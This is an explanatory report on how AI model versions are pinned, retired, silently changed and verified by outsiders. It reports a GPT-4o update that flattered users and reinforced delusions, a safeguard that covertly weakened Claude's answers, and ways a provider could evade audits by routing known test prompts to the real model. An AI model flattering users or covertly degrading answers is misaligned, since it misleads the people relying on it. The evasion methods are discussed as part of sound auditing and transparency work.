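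### What happens when a pin runs out

Anthropic currently promises to keep each of its newer models for at least a year after release. For example, its *Model deprecations* lists 24 July 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Claude Opus 5. Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name, and Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. Every retirement Anthropic has announced since December 2025 came with 60 to 62 days' notice, close to the minimum. Developers using Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus got about six months' notice.

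OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in the API on 14 January 2027. It does not say whether the exception applied. By the end of October a developer had started a thread on OpenAI's forum complaining that the company had not given the required notice.

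An alias doesn't protect an app when a model is retired. In *Clarification needed*, another thread on the forum, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after OpenAI shut down the dated snapshot behind it, and whether migrating to the alias would be safe. By November, OpenAI was listing both names for shutdown on 11 December.

When Anthropic or OpenAI retires a model, requests to it fail, so the developer finds out at once. Google sometimes sends requests for a retired model to a different one. On 8 October 2026, it began routing requests for gemini-3.7-flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. Gemini 3.7 Flash had been out for eight weeks, and Google had advertised an introductory price for it through the end of December. The API changelog has no earlier warning of either change, though Google may have given one elsewhere.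 Google has also redirected requests for a model with a date in its name. In May 2025, it sent requests for gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to the preview released on 6 May.

Rerouting keeps an app running, which is better for many small apps. But it swaps in a model that the developer may never have tested, and users would see no error. For an app that gives advice about medicines, an outage is probably safer. Google says that calls to a retired model on Google Cloud typically return an error, so a developer using Google's models could get either result depending on which Google service they use.

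### A developer's upgrade

Suppose a company runs an app that answers questions about medicine leaflets, and has pinned gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would shut the model down in December, and now recommends gpt-6.1-sol as the replacement. The company first needs a set of test questions, ideally from real users, and a written standard for a pass. It then runs the questions through both models with the same system prompt and tools. OpenAI advises developers to compare the outputs, speed and cost before they switch.

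The company should then read the answers to the questions that only one model passed. Two models can have the same pass rate but fail different questions, and a new failure about children's doses matters more than a new success about storage temperatures. If an edit to the prompt fixes the new failures, the company has to run the whole set of questions again, because the edit may have broken something else. It can then move a small share of users to the new model, watch for complaints, and move the rest while it can still switch back to the old model.

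OpenAI's *API Overview* recommends pinned versions together with evals (sets of tests like this one) as the best way to keep an app's behaviour consistent. But OpenAI is closing its own evals service on 30 November 2026, eleven days before it shuts down GPT-5, and is sending developers to another tool, Promptfoo.

Developers also have less control over randomness than they used to. Testers could make a model's answers more repeatable by lowering its temperature, which sets how much chance affects the choice of each token. Google deprecated that setting in July 2026, and Anthropic removed it from the API version dated 21 October. A single pass or failure may therefore be luck, so a fair comparison needs many questions.

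### How many test cases?

Suppose the old model passes 90% of the time and the new one 85%. That would mean half as many failures again, which most companies would want to know about. The standard formula for the number of test cases needed per version is:

n = [1.960 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.90, p₂ is 0.85, and p̄ is their average, 0.875. The figure 1.960 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, so two equally good models would appear to differ only one time in 20. The figure 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real drop of this size four times out of five. The square roots measure how much pass rates vary by chance. The numerator is 1.7145 and the denominator is 0.0025, which gives 686 cases per version.

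A developer with 100 cases would detect the same drop about one time in five. Telling 90% from 87.5% would take about 2,500 cases per version, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

The formula assumes that each version gets its own random set of questions. If both versions answer the same set, the developer can compare them question by question and will usually need fewer questions. Suppose that on 7% of the questions only the old model passes, and on 2% only the new one does. The drop is still five points, but about 280 questions are enough. Asking one question ten times shows only how reliably the model answers that question, so it can't replace asking ten different ones.

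Rare harms are much harder to detect. A developer would need about 23,500 cases per version to notice that a harmful answer has gone from one conversation in 1,000 to two. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would produce 100 examples daily, but a test with 686 cases has less than a 7% chance of including even one. A developer who sees no harmful answers in that test can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about one in 230.

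Marking the answers would be harder and more expensive than running the models, particularly if a pharmacist has to read them. At the prices OpenAI listed for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, and assuming 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per call, running 686 cases on two versions would cost about $38. Running 23,500 on each would cost about $1,300 and produce 47,000 answers to mark. Developers can reduce this work by writing questions designed to provoke the harm, so that failures are more common in the test. This shows whether the new model fails more often on such questions, but not how often the harm will occur in ordinary use. Providers are much better placed to measure that, because they can see far more conversations than any one customer.

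### The 2023 argument over GPT-4

In the spring of 2023, many users thought GPT-4 was getting worse. Logan Kilpatrick, then at OpenAI, replied that models in the API "are static" and do not change without an announcement (quoted in Willison, 2023). Kilpatrick did not mention ChatGPT, which Willison suspected was updated much more often.

That July, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to identify whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%.

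Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had lost ability. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that it showed only a change in behaviour. All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. The March version of GPT-4 tended to say that a number was prime and the June version tended to say that it wasn't, but apparently neither checked much. The problem with the programs was that the June version put formatting marks around its code, and the researchers had tried to run the marks as part of the program.

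Chen, Zaharia and Zou later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, which is about what guessing would get. They attributed part of the drop to the June version being less inclined to reason step by step when asked. So the objection is right about the most dramatic figures, and a model that skips the steps may well be able to solve the problem. But an app that depended on the old behaviour would have broken either way. The formatting marks, for example, were harmless in a chat window but would have stopped any program that expected bare code.

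The researchers could run the comparison, and their critics could check it, because OpenAI still offered both versions under dated names. Memories of how ChatGPT used to answer could not have settled the question. Developers now make such comparisons for their own products. In one thread on OpenAI's forum, developers discussed an apparent decline in non-English voice agents between a dated snapshot of gpt-realtime-mini and the undated name. A forum complaint is much weaker evidence than a controlled test, but other developers could try to reproduce the decline by calling both names.

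That is no longer possible once the old version is gone. In October 2026, someone on the same forum was looking for saved outputs from the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, one of the four that Chen, Zaharia and Zou had tested. Anyone who may need to compare versions later should save the old model's answers and the exact inputs before the provider retires it.

### What can still change

A pinned model may not receive the same input every day, because the provider can add text to a developer's request. OpenAI evidently added the date to requests for GPT-5, and by February 2026 a developer had complained on its forum that a date injected into the prompt broke evaluations. If a test asks whether a prescription from January is still valid, the right answer may depend on the day of the test. Even where the date shouldn't matter, the input in March differs from the input in September, so the tester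 can't attribute every difference in the results to the model.

xAI publishes the text it adds for some Grok models in a repository. Developers who know what text a provider adds can account for it in their tests and check a later copy to see whether it has changed. Other providers should be able to easily match this small disclosure.

The software and hardware that run the model can also change, as they did during Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025. Anthropic tells developers that if a model starts to behave differently under the same ID, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Developers also have to trust that the provider is running the model they requested, though outsiders have devised some tests for this. Pinning therefore narrows down the possible causes of a change in behavior, mainly by ruling out retraining.

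Users of consumer apps, who can't pin a version, also lose old models much sooner than developers do. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after the date of its API snapshot. Developers can call that snapshot until April 2027. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. Developers ended up with another 11 months. A determined user could have kept using the model through the API, but without the app's memory and other features.

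### Should old versions stay available?

Shortly before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, about 0.1% of users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) put at roughly 100,000 people. Many had grown attached to it and found GPT-5.2 colder, partly because OpenAI had added safeguards that screen for signs of health problems and discourage emotional relationships with the model. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, when it launched GPT-5, but brought it back after paying users said they needed more time to move their work.

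VentureBeat reported the opposite argument from Terre, a critic of GPT-4o. He held that training on human feedback had made the model especially prone to flattering users, mirroring their emotions and reinforcing delusions, and that the passion of the campaign to save it was evidence of the problem. The second claim goes too far as a general rule, since people also campaign to keep good products. But if a model's main fault is that it tells people what they want to hear, their affection for it is a poor reason to think it safe.

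When a provider fixes a dangerous behavior in a new version, every app pinned to the old one keeps the behavior until its developer migrates, and the people using those apps probably don't know which version they are talking to. The provider could retrain the old snapshot, but then the pin would no longer hold the model fixed, so it can add protection around the model instead. Anthropic can change the classifiers around a pinned model, which makes the pin less complete but lets the company block a newly discovered danger for customers who never upgrade. OpenAI reserves the right to shorten its notice period for safety reasons, which serves a similar purpose in serious cases.

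Retiring a model also hinders safety research because, as Anthropic acknowledges, researchers lose access to models they need for comparative studies. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but until then only Anthropic can run them. The two GPT-4o snapshots that OpenAI is keeping until January 2027 date from August and November 2024, so neither is the version that flattered users in April 2025. Outside researchers therefore can't request that version by name to measure how bad it was or check whether a new test would have caught it.

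Providers can limit the spread of an old model without removing it for everyone. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had already used them, saying this was to manage capacity. Such a rule keeps new apps off an ageing model and gives existing ones time to move, but it also shuts out auditors who first seek access after something goes wrong. For a model with a known flaw, it would make more sense to move ordinary customers off it fairly quickly and let researchers keep testing it.

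## Can outsiders verify which model and prompt produced an answer?

Pinning a model version is useful only if the provider runs the version it names. The customer sees only the text that comes back, and many other models could have written similar text. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists what a provider could run instead: a smaller model from the same family, another developer's model, a retrained variant, or a quantized copy, which stores its weights as less precise numbers and so needs less memory. Most of these would save the provider money. A provider might also swap models without meaning to cheat, for example by sending requests to a different variant when its servers are busy.

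Outsiders can't reliably identify a model by asking it. When Cai and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's Llama, the models generally identified themselves as Llama. Without such a prompt, models could name their family and developer, but they gave their size or quantization correctly less than 5% of the time. A program trained to recognise writing style could distinguish a quantized model from the original no better than chance. Outsiders therefore need either a more careful statistical test or the provider's cooperation.

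### Comparing two sets of answers

Because a model picks its words partly at random, an auditor has to compare many answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapts the standard two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of samples could have come from the same source, for this purpose.

The auditor first needs a trusted reference, such as a copy of Llama downloaded from Meta and run on the auditor's own computer. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues gave the reference and the model under test 25 short Wikipedia snippets in five languages to continue. They collected an average of ten continuations per snippet from each model, with a limit of 50 tokens per continuation.

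Next, the auditor compares pairs of continuations of the same snippet and counts the positions where their tokens match. Suppose two reference continuations match at 12 positions on average, and so do two continuations from the endpoint (the address that serves the model), but a reference continuation and an endpoint continuation match at only 9. The auditor adds the first two averages and subtracts twice the third, which gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the result would be close to zero.

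To test whether a figure of 6 could be due to chance, the auditor can combine the two sets, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the figure, repeating this 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of the 1,000 random splits give 6 or more, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level.

With ten answers per snippet, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). After a Llama model was retrained for just 42 steps on programming examples, the test detected the change in its continuations of Wikipedia text more than half the time. A provider would probably struggle to hide a post-training update from someone with good reference samples from the original model.

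Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies were running for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and no single audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. In one example, all three of its continuations attributed a book to St. Martin's Press in 1988, while the reference gave more varied details. Altered weights could cause that, but so could a lower temperature setting. The test shows that the answers differ and leaves the auditor to find out why. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and disclosed this in the paper.)

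Honest providers can fail such a test because, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, they choose their own temperature, default system prompt and serving software, usually without documenting the choice. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents a test designed to ignore such differences. The test flagged a swapped model 78% of the time and a slightly changed temperature only 8% of the time, but it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the reasoning effort went from minimal to high. After an alarm, an auditor would still have to rule out a changed reasoning setting, which was one of the causes of the Claude Code complaints in 2026.

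A dishonest provider can pass an audit by recognising well-known test prompts and sending only those to the real model, or by swapping the model for only a small share of requests, so that most of the auditor's samples are genuine. Cai and colleagues found that the two-sample test became much less likely to detect swaps as the share of swapped answers fell. On smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the quantized model.

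### Forty one-word questions

A two-sample test needs a fresh reference sample for each model an auditor checks. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) instead keeps a file of reference answers and tries to identify the model directly. Parikh asked 94 models 96 questions requiring one-word answers, such as "Name a smell", eight times each, and recorded how often each model gave each answer. The models mostly give the same obvious answers, but each also keeps repeating a few unusual ones.

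Parikh identifies an endpoint by finding the model whose recorded answers make the endpoint's answers most likely. Suppose model A answered "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) six times out of eight, model B never did, and the whole panel named 19 different smells. His formula adds 0.1 to each count so that an unseen answer is unlikely but not impossible. This gives "petrichor" a probability of 6.1 ÷ 10 = 0.61 under model A and 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01 under model B, so that one answer makes A 61 times as likely as B. The formula multiplies these probabilities across all the questions. With 40 answers, it picked the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing.

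In October 2026 Parikh checked 96 endpoints for 13 open models through OpenRouter. The audit cost $7.20. He found that 92 endpoints matched the advertised model and four did not.

The clearest mismatch was an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick. Its answers were closest to those of Google's Gemma 4, and Maverick ranked 91st of the 94 candidates. It identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The token counts also matched Gemma 4. Models divide text into tokens differently, and the endpoint billed for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages, exactly as Gemma 4 would, whereas Maverick would have used 15, 40 and 21. It is hard to think of an innocent setting that would produce all three results. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter.

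The other mismatches are less damning. An endpoint for Kimi K2.5 answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2. Other K2.5 endpoints did the same when Parikh turned off their reasoning, so he concluded that a difference in settings was probably the cause. An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash looked like a Qwen model in one run and like Grok in two others, and Parikh left that case unresolved.

The fourth mismatch is the most relevant to silent changes because it was on the developer's own API. In two of three runs, Mistral's endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 gave answers closest to those of a later release, Mistral Small 2603. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the older name. It may also have been serving the right model with a short piece of added text, since each request was billed for 12 more tokens than with other hosts. Both releases divide text into tokens the same way, so token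 counts could not show which one was running, and Parikh left this case unresolved too.

In good conditions, his method can usually tell apart two releases by the same developer. With all 96 questions, it identified the exact model 98.4% of the time from a panel that included 14 versions of Claude. However, all the remaining errors were between models of the same family, which an auditor looking for an unannounced update needs to distinguish, and in the Mistral case the result was inconclusive.

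### Reading a hidden prompt's length from the bill

Providers normally charge for all the input a model processes, so users can tell from a bill that someone has added text. Parikh sent "What is today's date?" to many models without a system prompt. He was billed for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. On repeat calls, 1,152 of Grok's tokens came from a cache, so most of the added text was identical each time. He could not read the added text or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

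This suggests that someone could monitor the hidden text very cheaply by sending the same short question every day and recording the token count. They would notice when the text grew or shrank, but not when an edit kept the length the same, and they would learn nothing about the wording.

A token count would also miss text that the provider doesn't bill. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-5, gave the correct date although the question was billed as only 11 tokens, and so did Muse Spark 1.3 at 12 tokens. The date may have reached them as unbilled text or by some other route. A token count therefore shows only the minimum amount of text a provider has added.

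Hidden prompts also make identity tests less accurate. Giving 14 models a made-up persona, "Ava", lowered the accuracy of Parikh's test by 9 to 16 percentage points in most comparisons. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which Parikh cites, reports that model equality testing wrongly rejected correctly labelled models 67% of the time when a provider had inserted a prompt.

### No independent copy of a closed model

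Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone with enough hardware can produce reference answers. For GPT-5 or Claude, reference answers can come only from the maker's own API, which is enough to check a reseller. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compares "shadow APIs", which resell access to closed models, with the official service. One reseller's versions of GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed significantly from OpenAI's on maths and science questions. The same comparison can't show whether OpenAI itself is running the model it names, because the reference answers would also come from OpenAI.

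Parikh's records of closed models also have this limitation. They describe whatever Anthropic was serving as "claude-opus-5" when he collected them. If Anthropic had been serving something else under that name from the start, the endpoint would still match his record.

Outsiders can compare a closed model's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest. An auditor who saved a few hundred answers in March can collect new ones in September and run the two-sample test. A significant difference would be evidence that something had changed under the same model name, though the change could be in the weights, the added text or the serving stack. Parikh ran a rough version of this check on 14 models and found that their most common answers matched those from weeks or months earlier on 89% of questions. He found about the same agreement between two halves of a single day's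 answers.

It is difficult for outsiders to verify which model and prompt produced an answer in a consumer app. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that users and outside auditors typically see only a fixed interface and cannot control the prompts or sampling behind it.

### Committing to a prompt with a hash

Attestation requires the provider to commit to what it ran. The simplest tool for this is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string. It is practically impossible to find two texts with the same string, or to recover an unknown text from its string.

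SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters that begin d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence produces a very different result, which begins ef537f25.

If a provider published such a hash each time it changed its system prompt, the public could see when the prompt had changed without seeing its text. If users complained about answers from a particular afternoon, a regulator could demand the text for that afternoon, hash it and compare the result with the published hash. Any later edit to the text, even removing a full stop, would make the two hashes differ. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes this kind of arrangement, in which a provider publicly commits to information and later opens the commitment for a regulator.

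The provider should add a long random number to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, someone who already had most of the prompt could test guesses about the rest. For example, they could hash a version of Grok's prompt containing the words "even when asked" and see whether the hashes matched.

A published hash commits the provider to one version of its prompt, but it doesn't show that the servers used that version. An employee who changed the prompt without review, as in the Grok incident of May 2025, might have left the old hash in place. *AEX* (2026) proposes separate hashes of the customer's request, the model's output and, optionally, the request as the provider ran it after any rewriting. The last hash could cover an inserted prompt, but it applies to a request the provider can explain publicly, so it might well not cover a secret prompt.

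Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, correctly objects that a signed receipt is only a statement by the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. Such receipts could still be useful, because a company that lied in them would create many false records that a court or a former employee could later expose.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors can provide signed evidence of which program they are running. They keep the program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, hash it when it loads, and sign the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. A customer can check the signature and compare the hash with the expected one. With a closed model, an independent auditor would first have to inspect the program and weights and confirm their hash. Otherwise, the customer could tell only whether the hash had changed since the last check.

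The signature covers only what the chip has hashed. If the program loads the system prompt later from an ordinary database, an employee can edit the prompt without changing the signed hash. To cover the prompt, the provider would have to hash it as well, or write the program to reject any prompt without an approved hash.

Song cites measurements by Cai and colleagues on an Nvidia H100, where the protection reduced throughput modestly, by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust that the chip resists attacks that infer secrets from its timing or power use. Song adds that the method doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

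### A proof for each answer

Song's own proposal doesn't require trust in either the provider or the chip maker. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a checker confirm that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

The provider first publishes a model_id, which is a commitment to the model's weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rules for picking tokens. It then serves customers almost as usual while recording intermediate results. After an answer is complete, the provider commits to that record, and a program picks random parts of the calculation to check. The proof shows that the provider holds a record of a calculation that fits the model_id, answers this request and produced this response, with errors below a set limit. The weights, hidden prompt and hidden reasoning stay secret.

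By default, the guarantee applies when at least half of the computation is wrong, because each random check then has at least an even chance of hitting a bad part. The less demanding of Song's two modes runs 51 checks for each part of the job, so the chance that all of them miss is at most one in 2⁵¹, or about one in two quadrillion. Even a provider that retried a billion times would have less than a one in a million chance of getting a false proof accepted. This mode needs an outside party to supply an unpredictable number after the provider has committed to its record.

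The formal guarantee doesn't cover cheating below the limit, and half is a high limit. Lowering it to 10% would take between six and seven times as many checks, and the work would grow roughly in proportion. The hidden prompt is checked more strictly, because every proof compares all of it with the commitment. In Song's tests, the verifier accepted an honest answer and rejected 13 kinds of cheating, including an altered hidden prompt and a quantized model.

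With Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about 600 million parameters, proving an answer took roughly 103 times as long as producing it (about 570 seconds versus 5.5). The proof was 8 MiB, and checking it took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song also proved answers from a model with four billion parameters, but with only six random checks instead of 153. Commercial chatbots probably run on much larger models, and nobody has yet shown that this design is practical at that size.

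Song therefore suggests that providers commit to every answer but prove at most 1% of them, chosen at random. Even that would roughly double the computing bill at current costs. If a provider used the wrong prompt for 1,000 answers and 1% of answers were checked, the chance that none of the 1,000 would be selected is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Random checks would be good at detecting an edit to a popular chatbot, even one that lasted an hour, but much less useful to a user who wanted proof about one particular answer.

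The design rests on several assumptions, some of them about cryptography, including that certain hash functions behave like ideal random ones. Song used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify many steps, but not to verify that the working code matches the mathematical model. There is also no full proof yet that the newest version keeps everything secret. The work is by one independent researcher, and cryptographers may find flaws when they examine it.

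Another assumption is that the provider's hardware rounds numbers within declared limits. Song tested 3,024 rows in two types of layer, and PyTorch, a common software library for AI, exceeded those limits in 2,268 of them in its default configuration. This would not help a provider cheat, but an honest provider with those settings could not prove its answers.

The public would learn little about an edited prompt even from a perfect proof. The provider would have to publish a new model_id, which would show that something had changed. But Song makes the certificates for weight updates and prompt updates the same size to avoid leaking information, so an outsider couldn't tell whether the company had retrained its model or corrected a typo in the prompt.

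Song starts from the claim that customers of closed-model APIs cannot verify which hidden prompt a provider used. If so, no major provider offers a usable attestation of its system prompt. The claim comes from the introduction to a technical paper rather than a survey of providers, so it is weak evidence about what each company offers.

### A swapped model, an edited prompt and a changed classifier

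A changed safety classifier is the hardest of the three to catch. Harmless requests such as "Name a poet" would be unlikely to trigger one, so an identity test could give the same result before and after the change. An auditor could send borderline requests and count the refusals, but a stricter classifier and a more cautious model would both raise the count. Song leaves external classifiers out of the first version of the proof system, although a provider could commit to a classifier as a separate model.

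| Method | Swapped model | Edited system prompt | Changed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | Often detects it, given a trusted reference | May detect a difference, but can mistake it for a swap | Only if the test prompts trigger the classifier |
| Parikh's one-word questions | Usually names the model, if it is on the panel | May make the model harder to identify | Unlikely to detect it |
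| Billed tokens | Can reveal a model that divides text differently | Reveals a change in length, if the provider bills for the text | No |
| Published hash | Shows what the provider committed to, not what it ran | Same, and an auditor can check the text later | Same, if the provider also commits to the classifier |
| Trusted hardware | Yes, if the chip hashes the weights | Yes, if the chip hashes the prompt | Yes, if the classifier runs inside the protected area |
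| Song's proofs | Yes, for answers the provider has to prove | Yes, though the wording stays secret | Not in the first version |

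## What can change behaviour without appearing in these records?

At least eight kinds of change, including a change to the safety classifier, can alter a chatbot's behaviour while its name and published system prompt stay the same. Companies make some of these changes on purpose and others by accident, and outsiders often can't tell which has happened. At Anthropic, complaints twice went on for weeks before the company found all the causes.

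### Retraining and routing

The best-known way is to retrain a model and keep its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025. In less than a week, the name GPT-4o covered the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a corrective prompt that OpenAI added before rolling back the update. During the rollout and the rollback, two users could get different versions at the same time.

A published prompt would have shown the corrective edit but not the retraining that made it necessary, while a good release note could have shown both. Developers can avoid this kind of change by pinning a model version, but ChatGPT's users did not have that option.

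A faulty router can make a model seem worse without any change to its weights. OpenAI's router for GPT-5 broke on launch day, 7 August 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result (quoted in Willison, 2025). Users learned the cause the next day, when Altman answered complaints on X and Reddit, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025). Developers who called a GPT-5 model by name didn't depend on the router.

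### Classifiers that redirect or weaken answers

After that failure, Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering. Seven weeks later, users found that ChatGPT was moving some of their messages to another model without telling them. lex-au's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* reports that telemetry (technical data about how the app was running) revealed on 27 September that some messages were going to an undocumented model named gpt-5-chat-safety. This is one individual's analysis, but The Decoder also reported that users had identified that model.

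Earlier in the month, OpenAI had described a router for "acute distress". After the discovery, OpenAI's Nick Turley confirmed a test covering "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category. Users couldn't turn the router off, and it was unclear when the switches happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

Turley's answer, quoted by Willison, was that users could find out which model was active by asking ChatGPT. This is a poor substitute for a notice because users must first suspect a switch. The router also chose a model for each message separately, so the model that answered "Which model are you?" may not have been the one that gave the puzzling reply. OpenAI's release notes of 3 October did mention the routing of distressed users, but users had already discovered it.

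Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how much a classifier can alter behaviour on its own. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, which was available only to vetted partners at launch. On cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5 scores far above the older Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, because its classifiers detect the requests and pass them to Opus 4.8.

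This makes outside testing harder. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which answers came from Opus 4.8. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal unless the evaluator had set up a fallback.

Suppose Fable 5 would pass 90% of the tasks in a test, Opus 4.8 would pass 70%, and the classifiers flag one task in ten, regardless of difficulty. Fable 5 would then score 88% in Claude Code and 81% through the API. If Anthropic tightened the classifiers to flag two tasks in ten, the scores would fall to 86% and 72%. Someone tracking those scores could easily conclude that Anthropic had retrained the model.

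When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, it also had a safeguard that gave users no sign it was active. Anthropic wrote in one paragraph of a 319-page system card that it would limit Claude's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. The model would still answer, but less well. Anthropic has since replaced that paragraph, but Willison (2026) preserves much of the original.

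Anthropic named three methods it might use. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors are numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its answers in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often extra ones, and leaves the rest unchanged. A developer who called Fable 5 by its fixed name would have seen the same name whether or not Anthropic was using any of these methods. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about three requests in 10,000, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, so an auditor sending ordinary questions would almost certainly have missed it.

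Researchers objected within hours. According to Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, their main complaint was that a tool should either do what people ask or tell them it won't. Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model with a notice in the app, and the API returns a reason for the refusal.

Anthropic's defence of the original design, reproduced by Willison, was that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them. It said it could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives. The company also warned that users might see more false positives as it refined the classifiers. The advantage is real, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it may build on it for weeks, whereas someone wrongly blocked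 by a visible safeguard can complain or use another model.

Anthropic disclosed the safeguard before anyone had detected it in use, but it did so in a launch document that few users would read to the end, not in its release notes.

### Defaults in a coding agent

A company can also change how much reasoning a model does by default. Claude has an "effort" setting that trades longer reasoning against speed and cost, and Claude Code sends the chosen level with each request. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

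Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box inside Claude Code, and after complaints it added notices at startup and a selector for the setting. Most users still stayed on medium effort. Some may have been happy with it, but others may never have connected a message they dismissed in March with the poor answers they got afterwards. A published system prompt or model name would not have helped them, since both can stay the same when the effort level changes.

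The word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April also changed a default, the length of answers. Outsiders had a better chance of finding this change, because readers of Piebald's unofficial list of the tool's prompts could probably have seen the new limit on the day it took effect.

### Text that comes and goes during a conversation

The third fault in Claude Code affected the model's access to its own earlier reasoning. The program normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can later refer to why it made a particular edit. On 26 March Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, to make them faster and cheaper to resume. It meant to clear the reasoning once per session, but a bug made the program clear it again on every later turn.

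Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things. Users saw it forget, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner, probably because the bug kept forcing the servers to reprocess text that would otherwise have been cached. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Even Piebald's list would not have helped, because the bug didn't involve the wording of any instruction.

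Chatbots can also receive extra text partway through a conversation, such as the reminders to Claude that Anthropic names in its published prompts. Anthropic says developers using its API can similarly insert a system message that applies only to the current turn. The message stays in the saved history, but the model doesn't receive it on later turns. If Anthropic's own apps handle reminders this way, prompt extraction would usually miss them, because a reminder would no longer be in the model's input by the time the user asked about it.

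According to *The long conversation problem*, a UX Magazine opinion piece hostile to Claude's long-conversation reminders, users report that long chats turn into discussions of the reminders themselves. This is weak evidence of how often that happens, but it suggests that some users learned about the reminders from Claude's replies.

In May 2026, Claude kept telling users to go to sleep. Fortune (2026) asked outside specialists for an explanation. Leo Derikiants, who co-founded a small AI research lab, thought a hidden system prompt might be influencing the model. The head of OpenMind, a company that makes software for robots, thought Claude was reflecting the many books in its training data about people's need for sleep. Outsiders had no good way to tell whether the system prompt or the training data was responsible. Anthropic's archive can show whether the published core prompt mentioned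 sleep, but it can't rule out that a reminder or one of the unpublished versions of the prompt caused the behaviour.

An app's stored memories about a user can also change its answers. A detail saved in March can influence an answer in June, and it would rightly never appear in a public record. Users can at most learn from a release note that a memory feature exists and whether it is on by default.

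### Search results

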